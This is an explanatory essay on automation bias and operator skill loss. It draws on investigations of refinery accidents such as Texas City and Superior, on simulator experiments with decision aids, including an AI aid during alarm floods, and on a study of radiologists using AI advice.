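The tower's gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. During the night, an operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99%, although the written procedure called for 50%. The liquid was 13 feet deep, four feet above the top of the gauge's range. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on throughout the start-up. A separate alarm should have sounded at about 78% but had failed, and nobody noticed. The night operator left before the end of his shift without recording which steps he had completed.

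In the morning, the day board operator got confusing instructions about which storage tanks were full. He believed he should not send the tower's heavy product to storage, so he closed the outlet valve at the bottom. He restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m. Feed flowed in at a rate of about 20,000 barrels a day, but little or nothing flowed out until 12:59 p.m.

| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
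|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The gauge was a displacer, which measures how strongly the liquid pushes up on a submerged body. It works differently from the pressure gauges Lieberman describes, but it also gives false readings when the liquid rises too high. Once the liquid covers the whole body, the push depends only on the liquid's density. The liquid became less dense as the tower warmed up, so the reading fell while the real level rose.

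The board operator expected the level to fall as the tower heated, because he had seen it happen at earlier start-ups. The second alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm his expectation. But operators routinely filled the tower above the gauge's range, so the gauge may have misled them in the same way before.

Some evidence on his screens contradicted the gauge. They showed about 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The second figure was false, but even if it had been true, the tower and the equipment connected to it would have been gaining

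(20,000 − 4,100) ÷ 24 ≈ 660 barrels an hour

or nearly 2,000 barrels in three hours. The operator thought that some of the liquid was filling other equipment, because nobody had told him that the night shift had already filled it. He followed a gauge and a silent alarm against available evidence, which fits the definition of automation bias. But the two flow readings were on different screens, and neither his training nor the procedure explained how to combine them.

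### An intervention that came too late

At 12:41 p.m., the pressure in the tower jumped to 33 pounds per square inch. The crew blamed overheating, which had caused similar jumps at earlier start-ups. They vented gas, turned down the furnace and began to open the outlet valve.

Opening the outlet was the right remedy, but by then it also did harm. The hot liquid leaving the bottom of the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The tower now held less liquid, but what remained was expanding and starting to boil, and at 1:14 p.m. it spilled over the top. Bainbridge's argument concerns an operator who has to step in suddenly, but this one had been at the console all morning and still misunderstood the state of the plant.

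The liquid forced open three relief valves and ran into an old drum with a stack open to the air. It reached the top of the stack less than four and a half minutes after the first valve opened, and the vapour exploded at about 1:20 p.m. The operators had cut the fuel to the furnace but never stopped the feed. Stopping it by then would probably have made little difference, and the time to intervene had been during the previous three hours. In the six minutes that the relief valves were open, the feed added about 3,600 gallons, while the valves let out about 51,900.

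The automatic controls might have prevented the accident if the operator had used them. Under the procedure, he was supposed to put the outlet valve under automatic control with a target level of 50%. Because the false reading stayed well above 50%, the controller would presumably have kept opening the valve and drained the tower. He preferred to control the valve by hand and keep the level high, because a low level could interrupt the flow to the furnace and shut the furnace down. CSB points out that the tower also lacked an automatic shutdown or interlock triggered by a high level. Such a system would have needed its own working sensor to help here.

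### BP's explanation and CSB's

BP's own investigators blamed staff who did not follow policies and procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) reports that the investigators listed start-up procedures and the "application of knowledge and skills" together as one of four critical factors.

CSB agrees that the crew departed from the procedure, but it also asked why. Crews had done the same in most of the 19 start-ups over the previous five years. Managers had computer records showing this, yet every year they certified that the procedures were up to date. CSB's explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because a replacement for this operator would have had the same gauge and screens and would have learned from crews with the same habits.

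Supervisors also knew that some instruments were faulty. Operators had reported a fault in the level gauge before the start-up, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it. The glass tube for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years. When technicians began testing the critical alarms the day before the explosion, a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up. He then signed the form to say they had finished. People skipped these checks to save time, which is a different problem from complacency.

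Staffing was also thin. The board operator ran three units, and BP estimated that this would take 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when the units were running steadily. CSB cites research in which workload more than doubled during upsets. If the workload doubled in just one of three equally demanding units, the work would take 14 hours. An internal review in 2001 had called for a second board operator at planned start-ups, but there wasn't one. The one supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and two experienced technicians were working elsewhere.

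CSB considers fatigue a likely contributor. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and slept about an hour and a half less than he needed each night, a total of 43.5 hours of lost sleep by CSB's count. CSB believes tiredness made the crew fixate on the pressure without asking what caused it. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove from one accident. The supervisor, who had 20 years' experience with the unit, phoned in shortly after 1 p.m. and also suggested relieving the pressure. He may have been tired too, but a rested person who had heard only about a pressure problem could easily have given the same advice.

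The evidence on training is stronger. BP did not teach its board operators about the dangers of overfilling towers or the importance of material balances. Between 1998 and 2004, it halved the training department's budget to $1.4 million and cut its staff from 28 to eight. The 2001 review had called for either a simulator or regular group discussions of emergencies. The operators got no simulator, and the board operator's records list one such discussion.

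The console operator had worked at the console for six years and had taken part in four start-ups in the previous five years. But operators had filled the tower too high before without causing an explosion, so they had come to believe it was safe. More start-ups of the same kind would probably have reinforced the habit. He needed practice in which someone showed him the true level in the tower afterwards.

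Misleading instruments, missing knowledge and poor management therefore caused the Texas City explosion, and too little checking contributed. Alarm overload does not explain it, because the hundreds of alarms in the control system came at 1:20:04 p.m., and CSB uses them to establish when the explosion happened.

### Overfilled vessels at Buncefield and Whiting

In December 2005, operators at Buncefield, a fuel terminal north of London, were relying on a gauge that had stuck while petrol was flowing into a storage tank. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

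The flat line that Lieberman warns about was the sign of trouble, because the level in a tank cannot stay constant while petrol pours in. Staff showed automation bias if they saw the line and trusted it, or complacency if they did not look because they expected an alarm. Either way, they only had to notice that the tank was still filling and stop the flow, which required no manual skill that they could have lost through automation. The gauge had also stuck before, so the managers who kept it in service share the blame with the staff who watched it.

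That same month, an operating crew overfilled a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. In CSB's account, the accident closely resembled the one at Texas City: the unit was starting up, the outlet was closed and the level gauge had failed. Liquid got into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. The gauge was newly installed, so years of neglect did not cause its failure. Pressure gauges on the tower could have warned the crew, but they were also broken.

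These accidents seem to reflect a common problem. The CSB cites a review of 900 distillation tower malfunctions by Henry Kister, an expert on operating the towers. More of the problems began at the base of the tower than anywhere else, and half of those involved a high liquid level. Kister blames these high levels mainly on faulty measurement and control, and advises against starting a tower without a reliable level reading. An operator can follow that rule without diagnosing anything, but a supervisor under pressure to restart has to accept the delay.

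### A rarely practised shutdown at Superior

On 26 April 2018, the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, was shutting down its catalytic cracking unit for planned maintenance. In this kind of unit, hot powdered catalyst circulates between a reactor, which contains oil vapour, and a regenerator, where air burns carbon off the powder. Operators have to keep the air away from the oil vapour. The most important safeguard during a shutdown is a barrier of steam, according to WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network.

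Before the 2018 explosion at the Husky Superior refinery in Wisconsin, the crew did not set up the steam barrier or purge the air from other equipment, according to Insurance Journal's *Lack of Safeguards Led to Wisconsin Refinery Explosion* (2023). A badly eroded valve let air flow into the rest of the unit. Two vessels exploded, and debris hit an asphalt tank about 200 feet away, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* on its training recommendation. Burning asphalt spread through the site. The accident injured 36 workers, and more than 2,500 residents had to leave their homes, according to CSB's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* (2022).

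Neither the head operator nor the board operator at the Husky refinery had ever shut this unit down for maintenance. FOX 21's *CSB Releases Its Final Report On What Led To Husky Refinery Explosion* quotes CSB's finding that the refinery's only console training for this shutdown was on the job. But the previous maintenance shutdown was five years earlier, before either of them had qualified as a board operator, so neither had had a chance to learn it at the console.

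A longer career at the console might not have helped much. Suppose a refinery shuts the unit down every five years, four crews share the shifts, and each shutdown takes two shifts. Two of the four crews would then take part in each shutdown, so an operator would do one every ten years on average.

The knowledge was missing elsewhere at the refinery too. Federal labour inspectors said employees with little experience sometimes trained new ones, FOX 21 reports. Chemical Processing's *CSB* (2023) reports that managers relied on inadequate knowledge within the refinery instead of consulting outside experts, and that staff did not know of guidance issued after a similar accident in 2015.

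That earlier accident was at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* notes that both refineries had foreseen in their hazard analyses that a valve might fail and let air and hydrocarbons mix. The safeguards they listed against this were ineffective. At Superior, the refinery had also recorded erosion of the valve in 2008 and 2013, according to WPR. A better-trained crew might have set up the steam barrier, but they would still have had to work with a valve the refinery knew could leak.

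CSB later recommended monitoring flows, pressures, pressure differences and catalyst levels during shutdowns, and deciding in advance what to do if any of these goes outside its safe limits (CSB, *Status Change Summary* on shutdown safeguards). Without such limits, an operator can read a pressure correctly and still not know that it is dangerous.

The main causes in these accidents were operators' lack of knowledge and practice and the management failures that produced it. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) lists six safety issues, which include process knowledge and safeguards for shutdowns and start-ups but not alarm overload or operators' attention.

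### A long upset at Toledo

In September 2022, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, were struggling with a long process upset when naphtha, a light liquid hydrocarbon, got into the fuel gas system. Two workers died in the fire that followed. Liquid had also entered the fuel gas at Whiting 17 years earlier. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), the board's report on Toledo also mentions Texas City among several publicly investigated incidents.

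At Toledo, the control room faced an alarm flood during the upset. Even at the lowest rate that counts as a flood, an operator would get about 500 alarms in eight hours. Answering that many alarms leaves little time to work out where the liquid is going, and complacency is an unlikely explanation when operators are this busy.

During a long upset, unlike a sudden failure, the crew has many chances to shut the unit down. Operators may be reluctant to do so because each small correction can seem reasonable at the time, and a shutdown is costly and can itself be dangerous, as it was at Superior. HSE criticised this reluctance at Milford Haven. A refinery can decide beforehand which conditions require a shutdown, so that a tired crew does not have to argue for one during an upset.

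### Sorting the causes

The table compares how well the investigations support each type of cause. "Weak" means the findings described here give little evidence for that cause, though it may still have contributed.

| Accident | Too little checking | Missing knowledge or practice | Misleading instruments | Alarm overload | Staffing or management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
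| Texas City, 2005 | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Superior, 2018 | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Toledo, 2022 | Weak | Unclear | Unclear | Strong | Moderate |

The last column is the least informative, because investigators can almost always find a manager who could have prevented an accident. Bad management also contributes to the other causes. At Texas City, for example, it left the operator with a gauge that gave false readings and no training in material balances. The table is more useful for choosing a remedy. A refinery that responded to Milford Haven by telling operators to pay more attention would not have fixed the valve, the displays or the alarms.

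### Skills that operators never learned

To show that automation caused skill loss, an investigator would need evidence that the operator did the task better before it was automated. None of the five accidents provides such evidence.

Texas City comes closest to a test of skill loss, because CSB examined the operators' training in detail. It found that nobody had taught them to calculate a material balance or recognise an overfilled tower. CSB did not compare the board operator's performance with his performance years earlier, so it could have missed a decline in his skill at controlling the unit by hand. But the start-up required a lot of manual control, and he had done four start-ups in five years.

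The operators at Superior had never learned how to shut down the unit. This resembles the failure to acquire skill that automation can cause, except that automation had not taken over this task. Operators seldom did it because the unit ran for five years between maintenance shutdowns. A refinery with the same schedule and no advanced process control would have had the same problem.

Automation may still have contributed indirectly by leaving operators fewer small upsets to learn from, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. To show that this happened, researchers would need to compare how operators from more and less automated units handle the same shutdown.

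The refinery may have lost knowledge even if no individual did. Crews had shut the unit down before, so some people there must once have known how, but they may have retired or moved on before teaching their successors. Testing the current operators every year would not reveal such a loss, because their scores would have been low from the beginning.

### The upsets that nobody investigates

Investigators usually study events that went badly wrong, and rarely those in which an operator noticed a flat trend line, sent someone to check the gauge and stopped the feed. Accident reports therefore cannot show what share of upsets operators handle successfully, or the probability of operator failure that refineries use when they count an operator as a safeguard.

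Refinery accidents also give a poor idea of how much practice helps. Suppose operators with recent practice face 500 serious upsets and fail to prevent an accident in 5, while operators without it face another 500 and fail in 10. Investigators would find a lack of practice in 10 of the 15 accidents. But they would find the same proportion if two-thirds of all operators lacked practice and it made no difference. To distinguish the two explanations, they would need to know how many operators lacked practice in the 985 upsets that were handled successfully.

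Comparisons between types of work have the same problem. CSB cites an industry safety body's estimate that process incidents are five times more frequent during start-up than in normal operation. Operators have less practice at starting units, but start-ups are also more dangerous because temperatures, pressures and levels are all changing. The estimate cannot show how much of the difference comes from lack of practice.

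Investigators also know that the tower overflowed. The missing 2,000 barrels look obvious to someone who knows this and has put both flow readings side by side. To find out how obvious they were on the day, researchers would have to show the same screens to other operators who do not know the outcome and count how many notice.

Some less serious events are on record. The CSB found eight serious releases from the isomerisation unit's blowdown system at Texas City between 1994 and 2004. In one, a tower overfilled after its level reading stuck at 91% while operators struggled for a day to lower the level. They shut the unit down and sprayed water until the release stopped. In another unit in August 2004, a gas detector alarm went off after liquid escaped from a similar stack, and operators again sprayed water and shut the unit down.

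These crews responded in time, but they were also lucky. Six of the eight releases formed a vapour cloud at or near ground level that could have exploded if it had met a flame or spark. A near miss should therefore count as a successful intervention only if there is a record of what the operators did before the danger passed.

The 19 earlier start-ups are similarly hard to interpret. If each had a 10% chance of ending in an explosion, all 19 would still pass without one about one time in seven. An operator who took part in only four would see no explosion about two times in three. Crews who had overfilled the tower for years could reasonably feel safe, but their experience was very little evidence that the practice was safe.

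The CSB could study those start-ups because the control system had stored the data. A refinery could review every upset this way, including those that ended well, to check how long operators took to notice the fault and what they did next. BP already had a program at Texas City for recording when a unit left its operating limits, but nobody had turned on the program's reports to managers, and it contained no upper limit for the level in this tower.

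## Testing whether control room operators can find a fault and take over

In a simulator, researchers can test many operators on the same fault, and they know in advance what the right response is. Accident investigators have neither advantage. But many of the experiments use students and simplified systems, so they are better evidence of how automation changes people's behaviour than of how well a refinery crew would cope with a real fault.

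### How a simulator test works

Participants first run the simulated plant under normal conditions for long enough to settle into monitoring it. Researchers then introduce a fault, such as a broken valve, to test whether participants notice it and deal with it. They may instead make a decision aid give a wrong diagnosis to test whether participants check the aid, or switch the automation off to test whether participants can take over manually.

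Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In their simplest scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails 60 seconds after the start. A pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops unless the person takes over the nitrogen valve and lets in gas by hand. The researchers calculated several scores from the simulator's log:

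- Reaction time runs from the fault until the person switches the valve to manual.
- Response time runs from the fault until the person's last adjustment of the valve.
- Recovery time runs from the fault until the low-pressure alarm clears.
- Accuracy is how close the person's setting comes to the middle of the range in the written procedure.
- Consequence is a five-point scale from a safe tank to an imploded one.

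The log also shows how many alarms the person silenced and how many screens they opened.

A group can do better on one of these scores and worse on another. In the hardest scenario, one group saw every alarm, while another had a system that filtered out the less critical ones. The group that saw every alarm set the cooling closer to the written procedure but let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm more often. A refinery should therefore judge operators mainly by whether the plant stayed safe, and use the other scores to find out why it did or didn't.

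None of these scores measures diagnosis directly. An operator may switch a valve to manual because they know what has failed, or because the pressure is falling and they want to do something. To tell the difference, testers have to ask operators what they think is wrong.

### Controlling a system and watching it

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested whether people notice failures better when they control a system or when they only watch it. Eighteen people either controlled a moving display or watched it. The failures were changes in how the system responded to the same control movement. People controlling the system detected these changes faster and more accurately.

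People who had controlled the system first were also better at detecting failures when they later monitored it, but practice at monitoring did not help people who later controlled it. This supports Bainbridge's claim that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills that their successors cannot be expected to have. The experiment compared people with and without manual practice and did not follow experts over time, so it is evidence about failing to acquire skill rather than losing it.

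A person who moves a control by hand also feels the movement. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens used a related experiment with 16 people to try to separate what people learn about a system by touch from what they learn by sight. The distinction matters for refineries because a console operator changes a target on a screen and doesn't feel the valve move. If the advantage of controlling a system came mostly from touch, refinery operators would get little of it. They would still know what they had changed and when, which should make it easier to recognise an odd response from the unit.

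MITRE, an American research organisation, describes earlier studies that found the opposite, in which automatic control seemed better than manual control for detecting failures. It contrasts them with five years of experiments by Kessel and Wickens, in which passive monitors were generally slower both to detect a failure and to recover from it. Both results are plausible, because someone controlling a system learns more about it but has less attention for everything else. These tasks required continuous tracking, whereas a refinery tower may take hours to overfill, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to a control room.

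### Why busy people miss more failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people check automation less when its reliability never changes. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

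After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well, and varying the reliability made no difference.

So these people could monitor the system, but did it badly when they also had other work. Someone who is short of time can reasonably look elsewhere if the automation has been working steadily. A console operator who runs three units and answers the radio is in a similar position. Telling that operator to be more vigilant won't create more time, and a simulator test with no other tasks will probably make their checking look better than it is.

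The sessions that produced good results for monitoring alone lasted no longer than about half an hour, so they don't refute Bainbridge's claim that attention fails after that point. Attention could still fail during a 12-hour shift, as she expected.

### A wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied what happens when a machine takes over more of the job. Their first experiment used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range. When a valve or sensor fails, an alarm sounds, and the participant has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the matching repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant has to control the affected system by hand.

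The simulator hides each reading until the person clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. This let the researchers see which readings people had checked before ordering a repair. To keep people busy, the simulator also required them to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The researchers trained 56 engineering students in one session of four and a half hours. On the second day, the students worked through five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults. No one had a decision aid in the first or last block. In the three blocks between, three groups of 14 had an aid and a fourth group did not.

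The aids were correct for all 18 ordinary faults in the three middle blocks. The researchers then added one more fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. They had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

| What the aid did | Average time to order the correct repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
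| Diagnosed it and listed the actions to take | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and carried out the actions after the student confirmed | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

While the aids were right, students who had one diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. When the aids gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, whereas only one of the 14 without an aid got the same fault wrong. If the aids had made no difference, a result this favourable to the unaided group would occur by chance about one time in 80.

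The unaided group's results show that students with this training could usually find the fault. The mammography experiment by Dratsch's team had no unaided group for comparison.

The experiment was too small to show that the most automated aid was the safest. Five of the 14 students who used it followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other groups of 14, which is practically the same result. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 36% from one of 50% would take about 180 people per group, by the formula given earlier for comparing two batches of cancers.

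The overall rate also varies between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with a similar simulator, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. A refinery therefore could not use the 43% from this experiment as the probability that its own operators would follow a wrong diagnosis.

### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven showed complacency, as they had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 showed automation bias, as they had opened every necessary reading and so had the evidence against the aid on their screens. Researchers can tell the two apart here from the students' clicks, but could not do so from the eye tracking in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues.

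The clicks also show how long each student kept a reading open. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. The extra time may be a result of noticing the error rather than the cause, since somebody who sees that a reading contradicts the aid will naturally stop and study it. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time per reading while the aid was right, which suggests that the students who caught the error were not simply slower or more careful in general.

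Manzey and colleagues describe some of these errors as looking without seeing, in which a person opens the right display but doesn't take in what it shows. In others, the person takes it in but trusts the aid anyway. Researchers can't tell from clicks which error occurred, and the two need different remedies. A clearer display could help someone who missed a contradiction, but not someone who noticed it and decided the sensor was probably at fault.

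Students skipped the most checks when checking took the most work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, which required two readings, and 91.1% for the hardest, which also required them to adjust the system and see how it responded. Those whose aid carried out the actions skipped the most steps on the hardest faults. They usually opened the readings but didn't make the adjustments. Refinery operators face the same temptation to skip a check when the only way to check a doubtful reading is to move a valve or send someone outside.

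A refinery could therefore be badly misled if it relies on its logs to show that operators check the automation. The logs would show that 11 of these 18 students had opened everything they should have. A test can show whether people understand what they open only if it includes cases in which the aid is wrong.

Such a test can surprise each operator only once. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a period of reliable operation. Once an operator has caught the simulator giving false advice, later tests measure how that operator behaves when suspicious. A refinery with 20 console operators therefore gets only 20 results from unsuspecting operators, all in the first round of tests.

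### What happened when the aid was switched off

In the last block, the students had to diagnose and control every fault themselves. Those who had spent two hours with an aid that diagnosed faults for them still diagnosed about as many correctly as in the first block. They were also faster, probably because they had had more practice.

The results for controlling the system were less reassuring. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults or listed actions kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. This difference was statistically significant, but Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak.

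It is also doubtful that this was skill loss. During the middle three blocks, the first two groups had to carry out the actions for 18 ordinary faults, while the third group only had to confirm them. The extra practice may have improved the first two groups while the third stayed about the same. Two hours is too short to show what happens to an experienced operator over several years.

The result still matters for a refinery introducing automation. Two groups of new operators could start with the same training and have equally good records while the automation works, but the group that had only confirmed the automation's actions could be worse at taking over. The refinery would not see the difference until the automation failed.

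### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Many engineers expect that automating each additional task improves ordinary work but makes a breakdown harder to handle. Single experiments are too small to settle this, so researchers have pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

The pooled results weakly support the trade-off. Performance in ordinary operation generally improved as the degree of automation rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. A value of 1 would mean that every step up in automation improved performance, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. Nine experiments also measured performance after the automation had failed completely. In these, more automation tended to go with worse performance, with a correlation of −0.34, and five of the nine showed this pattern.

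These correlations show the direction of an effect better than its size, because the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment only by which differences were statistically significant. In the life-support experiment, the first two aids tied and the third came last. That ranking gives a correlation of −0.82, close to the strongest possible value of −1, even if the loss of control was small.

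The harm looked greatest when the automation went from diagnosing problems to choosing what to do about them. Here the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory. The result is not settled, but it is a reason to test such automation carefully.

Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment with pilots that supports the same conclusion. In a simulation of ice building up on an aircraft, one aid told the pilots where the ice was and another also told them how to respond. Both aids helped when they were right, but when the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. Their performance fell more with the aid that also told them how to respond.

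But in another experiment with a life-support simulator, people took over better after using a more automated aid. This aid carried out its plan unless the person vetoed it, and its users spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out that this group had a fixed period in which to use the veto, so its time pressure differed from that of the others. The result may be due to the time available for checking and not to the degree of automation. Even so, it suggests that people can stay informed while a machine acts if its design gives them a reason to check and enough time to do it.

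Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off when they tested licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulators, and researchers who defend the trade-off have published replies. The simulator result deserves a good deal of weight here because a console operator has more in common with a licensed nuclear operator than with a student who learned a simulated plant the day before. Only three of the 18 pooled experiments used experts, too few to show whether experience protects people.

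Experience might protect operators from the trade-off, because experienced operators already know how a plant behaves and so have less to work out when the automation fails. However, tests with licensed operators usually have few participants, so they can easily miss a real effect. Given this dispute, a refinery has reason to worry about the trade-off but cannot assume that it will happen.

### AI advice during an alarm flood

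The formaldehyde experiment is more recent and closer to refinery work. Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed results from 87. One group had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. A second had the alarm filter, and a third had the filter and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both, plus an AI aid that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

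In the simplest scenario, the group with the AI aid reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms than the group with only the filter and on-screen procedures. The aid helped at least as much in a scenario where the main nitrogen supply failed. Participants had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and meanwhile reduce the pump's power so that the tank pressure did not fall too far. Those with the aid did this faster and more accurately, and the consequences were less severe.

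The hardest scenario included an alarm flood. A fault in the cooling system threatened to overheat the reactor, and only a field operator could repair it. The person at the console had to keep the reactor temperature under control for 18 minutes. People with the AI aid acknowledged more alarms than those without it but did not prevent significantly more failures.

The groups had only 21 people each, so the aid may still have helped a little in the alarm flood. The alarm filter did seem to help there. People with the filter failed less often than those without it (p = 0.034). That is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers compared these two groups on 31 measures and would expect one or two differences this large by chance. But the group with the filter also took longer to lose control of the temperature, and this difference was clearer.

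If both results hold up, a refinery with limited money should fix its alarms before it buys an AI aid for emergencies. The accidents at Milford Haven and Toledo involved alarm floods, so an aid that works best when few alarms are sounding would have come too late to help either crew.

The comparison also involves advice that was worth following. To find out whether operators would catch an error, a refinery would have to add a scenario in which the aid confidently attributes the fault to the wrong part of the plant, as in the life-support experiment. The faster reactions in the simpler scenarios would then need re-examining, because someone who acts within seconds of receiving advice has had little time to check it.

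### Hand control and diagnosis

To take over, operators must work out what is wrong and then control the plant. Practice may affect these two abilities differently. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation had left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but had done more damage to their awareness of the situation, their ability to diagnose failures and their decisions about what to do next. It had also made their minds wander more.

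The life-support experiment gave almost the reverse result. The students diagnosed faults as well as before, but one group controlled the system slightly worse. The most likely reason is that the students had used an aid for only two hours and had learned the nine faults the day before, whereas pilots may use automation for years, long enough to forget how to diagnose a failure they have hardly ever seen.

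It is unclear which result applies better to refineries. Flying by hand is partly a physical skill, and people seem to keep it well. Controlling a tower by hand from a console takes little physical skill. The hard part is judging how far to move a valve and how long to wait before moving it again, and Bainbridge expected that judgement to fade. So refinery operators may not be able to control a tower by hand after years of automation, even if pilots can still fly by hand.

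A simulator can test separately whether operators can diagnose a fault and whether they can control the plant themselves. Suppose a level sensor sticks while a tower is filling. Half the operators get only their usual screens, and the other half also get a message identifying the failed sensor. If only the group with the message brings the tower back to a safe level, the operators can control the tower but can't diagnose the fault. If both groups let the level swing up and down, they need practice in controlling it. The board operator at Texas City opened the right valve hours too late, and more practice at moving valves would not have helped.

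### What a refinery would have to measure

In *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, Zugec, Burress and colleagues at Chevron explain why they built a simulator programme for console operators. They write that managing an automated task without actively controlling it often erodes operators' skills in the long term, and that passive monitoring can make them less able to recognise and prevent upsets.

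They also describe a problem for newcomers. Upsets have become rarer, and an experienced operator is likely to be at the console when one happens. Less experienced operators therefore get fewer chances to learn, even if nobody's existing skill has declined. A refinery would then have a few very capable veterans and a growing number of operators who had never handled a serious upset.

These are informed observations from people who work with operators, not measurements. The account has no scores from before and after automation, and no comparison between operators on more and less automated units. Its writers were also explaining why their programme was needed. The account is some evidence that experienced people in the industry see a problem, but it can't show how large it is.

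The same account does describe how a refinery could measure skill. Expert operators choose the upsets that matter most and set upper and lower limits for the important temperatures, pressures and flows. The simulator then records how well each operator keeps them within those limits. The simulator should cover everything on the operator's console, because an upset in one large unit soon affects the others and adds work that a test of one unit alone would miss.

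Zugec and colleagues suggest measuring how fast skill fades by comparing an operator's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without training. The refinery, like a radiology department, needs a comparison group to find out whether automation is responsible. This group would be operators who spent the same period on a unit they often control by hand.

The second test should use a different upset of similar difficulty. A refinery about to put a unit under AI control should run the first test beforehand.

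Real upsets could add to this evidence with little extra effort. Amazu and colleagues note that plants already store records of operators' manual interventions, but hardly anyone analyses them. These records are harder to interpret than simulator results because each upset is different and nobody chose the fault in advance.

A simulator could also test the failure rate that refineries assume when they count an operator as a safeguard. Showing with reasonable confidence that this rate is below 0.1 takes 29 successes in a row, because operators with a failure rate of 0.1 would still pass all 29 tests about one time in 20. If they fail once, it takes 46 tests. To support the lowest rate that HSE allows, 0.01, operators would have to pass 299 tests in a row.

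A site with 20 console operators could complete 46 tests in just over a year if each operator did two a year. But the result would apply only to the group, because two tests are too few to learn much about any one operator. People in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, so operators who fail 1 test in 10 will probably fail more often in the control room at four in the morning after a quiet month.

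## Dividing the work between person and automation

How often people catch a machine's errors depends partly on choices a radiology department or refinery makes when it installs the machine. In radiology, these include when the AI's answer appears, what it looks like and how readily the software flags a scan. Refineries choose which steps to automate, which alarms to keep and how operators regain control. Both can also leave some decisions entirely to the machine.

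### Before or after the radiologist's own reading

Radiologists who record their own opinion before seeing the AI's are less likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

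When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answer from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the first group was right less often when the AI was wrong (62%, against 66%) and more often when it was right (96%, against 94%). These gaps are too small to mean much with so few people.

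Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not seem to take longer. The median was 139 seconds per X-ray, against 152 for radiologists who saw the AI's answers early, though speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. The drawback was that the eight radiologists made little use of the AI's advice, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers and keeping about 95% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, while neither group did better than 91%.

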